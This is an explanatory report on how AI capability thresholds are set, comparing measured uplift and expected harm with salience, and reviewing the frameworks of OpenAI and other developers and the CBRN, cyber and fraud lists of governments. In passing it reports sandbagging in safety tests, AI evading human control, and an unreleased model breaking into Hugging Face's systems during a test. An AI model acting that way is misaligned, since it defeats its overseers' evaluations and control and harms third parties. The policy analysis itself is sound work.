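# How dangerous AI capabilities are judged: measured uplift to harm versus salience

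## What uplift, expected harm and salience mean

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems publish safety frameworks. In these documents, each company names the abilities it considers dangerous and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main companies track three categories: cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research itself. Fraud is not among them, although a model that writes fluent, personal letters in any language helps scammers.

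Developers and governments can treat only one of two capabilities as exceptional even though both help wrongdoers. They may estimate that help with a pathogen adds more harm than help with fraud, after accounting for the other obstacles an attacker faces, or they may be influenced by the fact that an epidemic is easier to picture and more frightening than large-scale fraud. Distinguishing these reasons requires clear definitions, because people in the field use several of the relevant terms loosely.

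### Capability, uplift and risk

A capability is what a model can do and how well it can do it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds "in specific conditions". This matters because a model with software tools or more computing time may be able to do things it couldn't do without them. Most company rules are based on capabilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards.

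Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI system, compared with the same person using the best tools available without it. A model that can answer every question in a virology exam might add nothing for someone who owns the textbook, while a weaker model might add a great deal for a novice who doesn't know which question to ask. To separate these cases, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends trials with three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's output.

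The baseline is the situation against which uplift is measured, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Internet search alone is a lower baseline than internet search plus every model already on the market. If five successive models each make success 1.4 times as likely as the model before, no single step looks alarming, but together they multiply the chance of success by more than five.

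Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that company frameworks set limits on capabilities, which are only the source of risk. For harm to occur, someone must also want to cause it, pick a target and complete a series of steps. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a limit on risk itself, under which the likelihood of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage would not be allowed to rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds, but still advise companies to decide mainly by capability because risk estimates are too unreliable. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues could calculate expected harm from cyberattacks only by using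 their own illustrative values, and they found the evidence for biology too limited to support any number.

Sources define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares three uses of the word. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) means help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for changes between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to total risk. In this report, "uplift" always means what a person gains from AI access.

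### Difference and ratio

There are two ways to put a number on that gain:

- uplift as a difference = P(success with AI) − P(success at baseline)
- uplift as a ratio = P(success with AI) ÷ P(success at baseline)

Uplift and expected harm can rank the same two capabilities in opposite orders. Suppose, using invented figures, that people make 100 attempts a year to start an epidemic and a million attempts a year at fraud, and that AI raises the success rate of both.

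| All figures invented | Epidemic | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Success rate at baseline | 0.01% | 10% |
| Success rate with AI | 0.05% | 15% |
| Uplift as a difference | 0.04 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Uplift as a ratio | 5 | 1.5 |
| Harm per success | 1,000,000 deaths | $2,000 |
| Added expected harm a year | 40,000 deaths | $100 million |

AI helps the swindler 125 times as much as the would-be mass murderer when uplift is measured as a difference, but less when it is measured as a ratio.

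In medicine, *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for a type of clinical trial, recommends reporting both the ratio and the difference in risk for any yes-or-no outcome, because a ratio on its own can lead readers to overrate a treatment when the outcome is rare. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials reported both. The guideline also notes an advantage of ratios, which tend to vary less than differences across groups that start from different levels of risk.

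That steadiness is useful for assessing weapons, because an attack is a chain of steps. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance that a cyberattack succeeds by multiplying the chances of its phases, each conditional on the phases before it. Splitting the invented epidemic the same way into four steps, each with a 10% chance at baseline, gives the 0.01% in the table. If AI raises the chance of one step to 50%, the chance for the whole chain rises to 0.05%. The ratio is 5 for both the step and the chain, but the difference is 40 percentage points for the step and 0.04 for the chain.

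Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a real effect that matters for safety. By the usual formula, a trial of the single step would need about 30 people in each group, while a trial of the whole chain would need nearly 50,000 in each. No ethics board would allow a trial of the whole chain in any case. Among the biological studies in their survey that disclosed their number of participants, the largest had 100. Estimating a figure for the whole chain therefore requires measuring some steps, guessing the others and multiplying the results.

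Ratios also have problems when nobody succeeds at baseline, because the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating an infinite ratio as a flag for a novel capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. That seems reasonable as a warning, but it doesn't show the size of the uplift, since even a rise from zero to one in a billion gives an infinite ratio. A small study also can't establish that the baseline rate is zero, because no successes among 25 people is still compatible with a true rate as high as 11%.

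Many published ratios also compare scores rather than chances of success. The survey by Vaccaro and colleagues includes a ratio of 2.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. A plan that scores 2.5 times as high does not make an attack 2.5 times as likely. Even in a laboratory, "success" has to be defined, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for taking several measurements along the way instead of recording a single pass or fail. Company thresholds can be even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without stating how much uplift is material.

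### From uplift to expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity, summed over the possible events. For misuse of AI, Anterola and colleagues write it as a product of three terms for each type of attack:

expected harm = attempts a year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is this product with AI minus the same product at baseline. In the invented epidemic, 100 × 0.05% × 1,000,000 gives 50,000 expected deaths a year with AI, against 10,000 without it, so AI adds 40,000. The actual toll would be zero in nearly every year. AI turns a once-a-century catastrophe into one that happens about once every twenty years. The fraud losses, by contrast, rise from $200 million to $300 million and occur fairly predictably every year.

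Comparing deaths with dollars requires a price for a life, but the price hardly matters here because the epidemic is the greater harm at any value above $2,500 a life. The other inputs matter more. At $10 million a life, the two harms would be equal if AI added only ten expected deaths a year, so the estimate of 40,000 can be 4,000 times too high before the ranking changes. An error that large is possible because the estimate is a product of guesses. If the true number of attempts were one instead of 100, the true toll 10,000 instead of a million, and the true uplift a tenth of the assumed one, the estimate would be 100,000 times too high and fraud would be the greater harm.

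AI can also change terms other than the success rate. Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts into the number of people who try and how often each one tries. A tool that makes an attack look feasible may lead more people to try. If the invented epidemic attracted 200 attempts instead of 100, the added toll would be 90,000 deaths a year with the same uplift per person. A trial cannot detect this increase in attempts, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

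### Where countermeasures enter

A countermeasure is anything that stops an attempt or limits its damage. Some countermeasures are inside the AI system, such as trained refusals and classifiers (smaller programs that screen conversations for dangerous content). Others are outside it. DNA synthesis companies can screen their orders, software makers can patch flaws, and health services can vaccinate. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) raised this outside work, which they call societal resilience, to one of four main branches of safety research. They argued that growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

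Countermeasures scale down the success rate or the damage in the formula. Suppose screening DNA orders stops nine in ten of the epidemic attempts that would otherwise succeed, with or without AI. The success rates fall to 0.001% without AI and 0.005% with it. The ratio is still 5, but the deaths added by AI fall from 40,000 a year to 4,000. If vaccines then cut the deaths per outbreak from a million to 100,000, the added deaths fall to 400 a year. An uplift trial that measured only laboratory work would give the same fivefold result in all three cases.

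Suppose instead that classifiers block nine in ten of the people who seek the model's help, and that those people fall back on baseline methods. The model again adds 4,000 expected deaths a year, but the total is 14,000, compared with 5,000 under screening, because classifiers don't prevent the 10,000 baseline deaths that never depended on AI. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, writes in an explainer on AI and biology that biological risk exists without AI, even from non-experts, and that focusing on AI may draw effort away from older gaps in biosecurity. Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond the baseline with existing defences in place, is the right quantity for judging a model, but not necessarily for deciding where to spend money on defence.

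This calculation assumes that a countermeasure works as well against people with AI as against people without it. If a model also taught its users to evade the screening, the ratio would rise above 5 and the screening would protect less than calculated. Anterola and colleagues also account for how a company releases a model by multiplying the harm by an access factor. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public, below 1 for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. The same capability can therefore be tolerable in one form of release but not in another.

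### Salience, dread and three positions

Salience is how readily a harm comes to mind and holds attention, whatever its probability. Dread is a narrower term, used by psychologists who asked people to rate long lists of hazards. It refers to a cluster of qualities (catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable, involuntary) that makes people fear a hazard more than its average death toll would explain. An epidemic that someone started on purpose has all four qualities, while ordinary fraud has almost none.

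The formula for expected harm includes neither salience nor dread, but a strong reaction to catastrophe is not always a mistake. Someone may think a million deaths in one year are worse than a million spread over a century, because the sudden loss could cause hospitals and governments to collapse. This is a claim about severity, so an analyst can include the extra harm in the harm per success and debate its size. Dread distorts a judgement when someone gives an outcome extra weight out of fear, without any such claim about its severity.

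People who study which AI capabilities to treat as dangerous fall roughly into three camps. Some think developers and governments should judge each capability by its measured marginal uplift, and keep special safeguards for those that add substantial harm beyond the baseline. Others think a few capabilities warrant exceptional treatment before anyone has shown uplift, because the possible harm is too large and too hard to reverse to wait for proof. A third group thinks dread and salience draw attention towards vivid harms and away from common ones, and that decision-makers should correct for this.

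All three camps can put biological weapons at the top of their lists for different reasons, but they disagree about how to respond to the same evidence. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues report that several developers' evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. Someone who judges by measured uplift will want a trial next, because failing to rule out a risk does not measure it. Someone who favours exceptional treatment will consider the finding reason enough to act. Someone who worries that dread drives the ranking will ask why no company has to rule out a high risk of fraud.

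## Which capabilities developers and governments list as dangerous

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) lists four categories of catastrophic risk to track: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), persuasion, and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without human help. Fraud had a small place under persuasion, where OpenAI put its tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or passwords). OpenAI dropped persuasion, and therefore fraud, from the list sixteen months later.

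### OpenAI's first list

OpenAI graded each category from Low to Critical. It could release a model only if the model scored Medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could continue developing one only if it scored High or lower. A model about as persuasive as ordinary human writing counted as Medium. OpenAI (2023) expected such a model to significantly help "typical scams or spear phishers" (people who write deceptive messages to a chosen victim), as if they had hired a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce. The rules still allowed its release. A model counted as High if it could persuade as well as someone able to change a whole country's politics, and OpenAI's concern at that level was harm to elections.

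The CBRN levels roughly measured uplift, rising as the user needed less skill and as the weapon became more novel. A model at Low was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. At Medium, it gave meaningful help to experts who wanted to create a known threat. At High, it helped an expert develop a new threat or let someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course, create a CBRN threat. At Critical, it let anyone create a known threat, helped an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or did the whole job without human intervention. For cyberattacks, OpenAI suggested setting Medium at more than doubling the speed of skilled attackers on key tasks.

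OpenAI wrote that it chose these four categories by looking for the smallest set of "tripwires" needed for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It also wanted separate categories so that it could use specialists, test each danger in its worst form and fit safeguards to it. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to revise them.

Salience can influence a search that begins with the catastrophes people can envision, because vivid harms are easier to envision than dull ones. It may not have shaped OpenAI's list, since a careful calculation of expected harm might also have put biology and cyberattacks on it. OpenAI did not publish a calculation that would show whether the list reflects salience or expected harm.

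### The five criteria of version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dates from 15 April 2025. It has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. This time OpenAI gave explicit criteria. It tracks a capability if the risk it creates is all of the following:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) leads to severe harm.
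- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible scenario ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using existing tools but no frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the comparison.
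- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the severe harm at once, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

Only the "net new" criterion is directly about uplift. "Plausible" is close because it requires a causal path that runs through AI, but AI can be part of that path and add very little to it. "Severe" and "instantaneous or irremediable" describe the kind of harm. "Measurable" depends on the state of testing, so even a capability that could do great harm can fail it.

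How "net new" applies to biological weapons is less obvious, because states built them long before 2021. Under OpenAI's wording, a new kind of attacker counts as a new outcome, so a person with only basic training succeeding in making one would qualify. The same wording would cover a good deal of fraud. If one person can use AI to hold a million convincing conversations in fifty languages for a small fee, the scale and the cost are both new. So this criterion doesn't explain why biology is on the list and fraud is not.

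OpenAI's two criteria about the kind of harm are the main reason a harm like fraud can be left off its list. Fraud could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but only as the sum of many thefts, and OpenAI does not say whether separate incidents may be added together. Each victim's loss is immediate, but the loss to society builds up gradually, which gives banks and police time to respond. A steady harm could therefore fail these criteria even if its yearly toll were larger than the expected toll of a rare catastrophe that met them.

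This choice has a reasonable defence. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the new version, presents the criteria as a way to find capabilities the company should prepare for in advance. People can measure a slowly growing harm and respond as it grows, but a sudden or permanent harm may leave no second chance, so the safeguards have to exist beforehand. On that reading, the list ranks capabilities by how much they need early preparation, and leaving a capability off does not mean it was found to do less harm. People who quote such lists as rankings of danger go beyond what the criteria support.

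The criteria also leave out most of the terms needed to calculate expected harm. Each is pass or fail, and "plausible" requires only that a path to the harm exists. The criteria don't include how many people are likely to try or how likely they are to succeed, and they cover countermeasures only in terms of whether anyone could remedy the harm afterwards. A capability could in principle meet all five criteria even if DNA screening or software patches stopped nearly every attempt.

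OpenAI calls the overall judgement "holistic". It draws on its own research, advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government, and legal mandates. It says it promoted self-improvement to a tracked category because the risk is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, which are three of its five criteria. It removed persuasion from the framework for not meeting the criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its "Research Categories", largely because outsiders cannot fully study them without classified information. These categories cover capabilities for which OpenAI is still developing scenarios and tests, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a safety test) and the ability to undermine safeguards.

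### What "High" and "Critical" mean

Version 2 has two levels instead of four. OpenAI defines High as "capabilities that significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". A capability is Critical if it creates a real chance of severe harm by a "qualitatively new" route, one without a ready precedent. Models that reach either level need strong safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development. OpenAI commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

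The High level is consistent with the criteria only if "net new" refers to who can do the harm, on what scale and at what cost, because otherwise a risk cannot be both "net new" and an increase in something that exists. High then means that more people can follow a known route to disaster, or that people can follow it more often, while Critical means that AI has opened a new route.

The thresholds differ in how explicitly they require a comparison:

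| Category | High | Critical | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a threat without human intervention | Tools of 2021 for High; none for Critical |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | None |
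| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time for several months | OpenAI's own research in 2024 |

Only the High threshold for biology contains the word "counterfactual". To apply that threshold, OpenAI has to compare a novice who uses the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The fixed date makes it harder to overlook a series of small gains, because OpenAI compares every model with the 2021 tools rather than with the previous model. But the comparison no longer isolates what one new model adds. By late 2026 it measures what five years of AI progress have added, much of which may be available from other companies.

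OpenAI judges a model's capability against the tools available in 2021, but it chooses safeguards partly by looking at other developers' current models. Under a clause on marginal risk, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

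A threshold can be defined by uplift without anyone measuring uplift. OpenAI says its routine automated tests measure proxies for a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. The group then weighs all the evidence, and it can conclude that a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" without a trial that compares novices who have the model with novices who don't.

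The cybersecurity thresholds describe what a model can do, without specifying who is using it or a baseline for comparison. OpenAI mentions defences when explaining the thresholds, because it fears that automation could upset the current balance between attackers and defenders. But a model's abilities alone determine whether it meets a threshold.

The 2025 version raised some thresholds and lowered others. Helping experts with known biological weapons was a Medium risk in 2023 and has no level of its own in 2025. Helping an expert develop any new biological threat was enough for High in 2023, but the 2025 version mentions new threats only at Critical, and only if they are highly dangerous. In cybersecurity, the 2023 definition of Critical required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 definition is easier to meet because it requires this only for many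 well-defended critical systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used the 2025 wording on 1 September 2026, when the company rated its Astra model Critical. OpenAI published no risk estimate with these changes, so a reader cannot tell whether new evidence or a preference for workable rules led to each one.

### A second list, written for regulators

OpenAI now has two lists in force. On 28 May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union, while stating that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework covers four categories of "systemic" risk: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It brings back persuasion as harmful manipulation and nuclear weapons as part of CBRN, and it places self-improvement under loss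 of control.

OpenAI's new document also sets a far lower bar for severity than its Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for three of its four categories. The upper two tiers for CBRN repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework, including the comparison with tools available in 2021. The middle tier for cyber offence keeps the earlier wording about bottlenecks but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", so here OpenAI does name a beneficiary. The fourth category, harmful manipulation, has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to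 that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

OpenAI also says it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. This is closer to estimating expected harm than applying the five criteria is, although the tiers are still described in words, without probabilities.

The return of manipulation suggests that these lists depend partly on who requires them. OpenAI wrote the new document to meet legal requirements, and the European rules list harmful manipulation. It did not report finding that persuasion was more dangerous than it had thought in 2025. OpenAI notes that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

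### The announced rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had concluded that the framework, which mostly dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in the old framework, and that the company denied acting solely because of the breach.

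OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version yet. The company's *Safety* page, where it lists safety announcements, does not include one among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. The April 2025 version, which OpenAI linked to when it rated Astra in September, is probably still in force.

OpenAI's thinking may be changing. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports a later proposal, made by the company on 30 November, that the whole industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers have shown that their safeguards are sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would set common benchmarks using perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of text) and other tests.

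Such thresholds would depend on general ability, so no one would have to decide whether biology is more dangerous than fraud. They would also leave that question open, because the proposal is about keeping control of AI systems, and a fully controllable model can still help a criminal.

### Other companies' wording

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also have frameworks, and each words the comparison differently. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version, sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) ties its misuse thresholds, which include harmful manipulation, to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which covered cyberattacks and chemical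 and biological weapons, reserved its highest level for models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario.

These phrases can lead to different verdicts on the same model. The fivefold rise in the invented epidemic would probably count as significant help, but it would not count as uniquely enabling the attack, because some attempts would succeed without AI. Only the third test, additional expected harm, allows for countermeasures outside the model. Its verdict would depend on the other inputs to the calculation, such as the number of attempts and the strength of DNA screening.

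"Uniquely enable" is the most demanding phrase. If two companies release equally dangerous models, each can argue that its own model enables nothing unique because the other one exists. A baseline set at a date before either release, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline, rules out that argument.

### What governments list

The United States government listed dangerous AI capabilities before OpenAI did. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which required reports from developers of powerful models, listed three: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. The first describes uplift to novices, but the order didn't specify how much lower the barrier had to be. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

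California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

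Theft in this law includes theft by false pretences, so the law covers fraud, but only if the AI commits it without meaningful human oversight and the incident costs more than $1 billion. The definition therefore excludes a criminal who uses a model to write a million scam messages, however much money he steals, although it includes one who uses a model to help release a pathogen if enough people die.

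California's law also sets a baseline. It doesn't count a risk from information a model gives out if anyone could find substantially similar information publicly from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This counterfactual test leaves foundation models out of its baseline, as OpenAI's 2021 date largely does. But the test applies to information, and much of what novices lack is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. A model that coaches someone through a failed experiment may add a great deal to what they can do, even if every fact it mentions is public.

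New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill as passed set the minimum at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Neither legislature published a calculation showing how it arrived at 50 or 100. Such figures give companies a clear line, but they apply to the size of a single event and don't account for how likely it is.

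The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, specifies four systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI uses the same four. For CBRN and cyber offence, its document refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or to significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. These phrases cover who can attack and how much damage an attack does, which are two of the three terms in the formula for expected harm, but they leave out the number of attempts.

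Developers who follow the European code must also look beyond these four for systemic risks that are specific to the most capable models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely. The case for including a risk is stronger if it develops quickly, sets off chain reactions or is hard to reverse, much as it is under OpenAI's criteria. But the code also covers risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. A developer could therefore argue for including large-scale fraud or sexual deepfakes, which would be very hard under OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

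### The lists side by side

| List | Biological and chemical weapons | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Cyberattacks | Persuasion or manipulation | Automated AI research or loss of control | Fraud by human users | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under persuasion | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Research only | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
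| OpenAI, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without tiers | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| US order, 2023 (revoked) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| California | Yes | Yes | If the AI acts without oversight | No | Yes | No | No |

Biological weapons and cyberattacks are in every row, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the six lists were independent. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its five criteria, and it considers legal mandates when it assesses risks. It wrote its 2026 list to satisfy two of the other lists in the table.

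OpenAI comes closest to comparing a listed capability with an omitted one when it explains why it dropped persuasion. It cites its definition of severe harm and argues that many of the problems need society-level solutions, but it does not estimate the harm that persuasion does or might do. For sexual deepfakes and fraud, OpenAI says only that its other safety work addresses many harms below its severity threshold, and that it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks would receive attention in proportion to their size. Checking that proportion would require harm estimates for capabilities on both sides of the threshold, which OpenAI's frameworks do not provide.

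## The case for judging by measured marginal uplift

Withholding a model prevents only the harm that the model would have added. Anyone who could have done the same damage with a search engine still can. Safeguards also hinder legitimate users, because refusals that stop a poisoner will stop some toxicologists too. People who want to judge capabilities by measured marginal uplift therefore conclude that special safeguards require evidence of how much the model adds to the harm people could already do.

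They would hold every capability to this standard. Someone who wanted special safeguards for biology would have to show how much AI adds to the danger, and someone who wanted to leave fraud off the list would have to show that AI adds less there. Neither could rely on how frightening each harm is.

### From a threat to its marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked this position out in detail. They were writing about open-weight models, which a developer cannot take back after release. They adapted their method from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

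1. Threat identification: the analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it, their resources and how they would go about it. A lone hacker and a state agency are different threats.
2. Existing risk: the analyst establishes how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Existing defences: these include technical protections, such as spam filters, and laws. The analyst has to find out how well they work.
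4. Evidence of marginal risk: given the existing risk and defences, the analyst shows what the model adds. It may only repeat what is on Wikipedia, or help with an attack that current defences already stop. It may also create a new harm, or so much of an old one that the police cannot keep up.
5. Ease of defending: defenders will respond to a new risk, sometimes with the same models, so the analyst estimates how far they can reduce it.
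6. Uncertainty and assumptions: the analyst states what the conclusion depends on, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found all but one, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, incomplete. One of the six incomplete studies asked whether open models would help people obtain pandemic pathogens, but did not compare the models with information already on the internet. Such a gap means that the study alone does not show that open models increase the risk to society, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that it does not make the study wrong.

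They also applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had other tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual deepfakes, because open models let people without technical skill make images of a specific person, the software ran on an ordinary phone or laptop, and good defences were hard to find. So the method can confirm risks as well as dismiss them. They ranked a harm that OpenAI does not track above a form of cyberattack, a category every developer tracks.

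In their February 2024 verdict on software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions need checking again for the models of 2026.

### Phishing as a worked example

One of the seven studies was a 2023 paper by Hazell, who argued that criminals with little skill could use language models to write large numbers of personalised emails for spear phishing. Kapoor and colleagues gave the paper full marks for identifying the threat and partial marks for describing existing risk and possible new defences. They gave it none for the other three steps because Hazell had not analysed how well email services and operating systems already block such messages, whether open models could help criminals get past those protections, or which assumptions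 the argument relied on, such as that writing the emails was a significant burden for criminals.

An invented example shows why the missing steps matter. A criminal sends 100,000 messages. Filters stop 99% of them, 5% of the people who receive the rest click the link, and device protections stop 80% of those attacks, leaving 10 victims. AI then makes the messages twice as persuasive.

| All figures invented | Messages that pass the filters | People who click | Victims |
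|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| With AI, filters work as before | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| With AI, filters learn to spot AI text | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| With AI, varied wording defeats more filters | 2,000 | 200 | 40 |

A researcher who tested only how many readers the messages fooled would report the same doubling in all three cases with AI, although the number of victims could stay the same or quadruple. Showing that better lures add harm therefore requires sending them through real filters to protected devices. But AI-written messages don't have to evade filters better than human ones to add harm. If they evade them equally well, the number of victims doubles. A lack of evidence about filters leaves the marginal risk unknown and doesn't show that it is low.

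The comparison between open and closed models is also uncertain. A phishing email can look like an ordinary business message, because the malicious part is the link or attachment. A model that refused to write persuasive, personalised emails would be useless to honest marketers. A company that runs its own model can still look for suspicious patterns across an account, which no one can do when the model runs on a criminal's computer. How many criminals this monitoring catches has to be measured, and an analyst should not assume that the closed model is safe.

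When trials are not available, analysts can estimate uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models the risk from several kinds of cyberattack, including phishing, first assuming that AI gives attackers no significant help and then assuming that every attacker makes full use of it. It takes the difference as the marginal risk. Murray and colleagues, who describe the general method, base the no-AI figures on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. This method covers far more of the attack than a laboratory trial can, but its accuracy depends on the quality of the estimates.

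### Distance to harm

Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applied similar reasoning to individual attackers in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (August 2026). Musheno considers a capability dangerous when it materially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. In Musheno's analogy, a gate marks the point at which a specific harm becomes feasible for a specific actor, and its height represents difficulty, not severity. The actor's ladder is made of resources such as money, expertise, materials and staff. AI can add rungs, and the distance still to climb is the actor's "distance to harm".

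The same model can therefore be harmless in one person's hands and dangerous in another's. An explanation of uranium enrichment does little for someone without centrifuges or uranium, but it might help a state that already has a nuclear industry. Musheno wants separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states, each with and without the model. Evaluators would record six things:

- the harmful outcome
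- the actor and the resources that actor already has
- the bottleneck that the model weakens
- the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required skill
- the human and physical obstacles that remain
- any help the same capability gives to defenders

Musheno likens this to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) updated guidance on misuse of foundation models, which also takes a marginal-risk approach. The image of a ladder is misleading in one respect, because the chances of completing each step of an attack multiply rather than add up. If one step is impossible, the attack fails however easy the other steps are.

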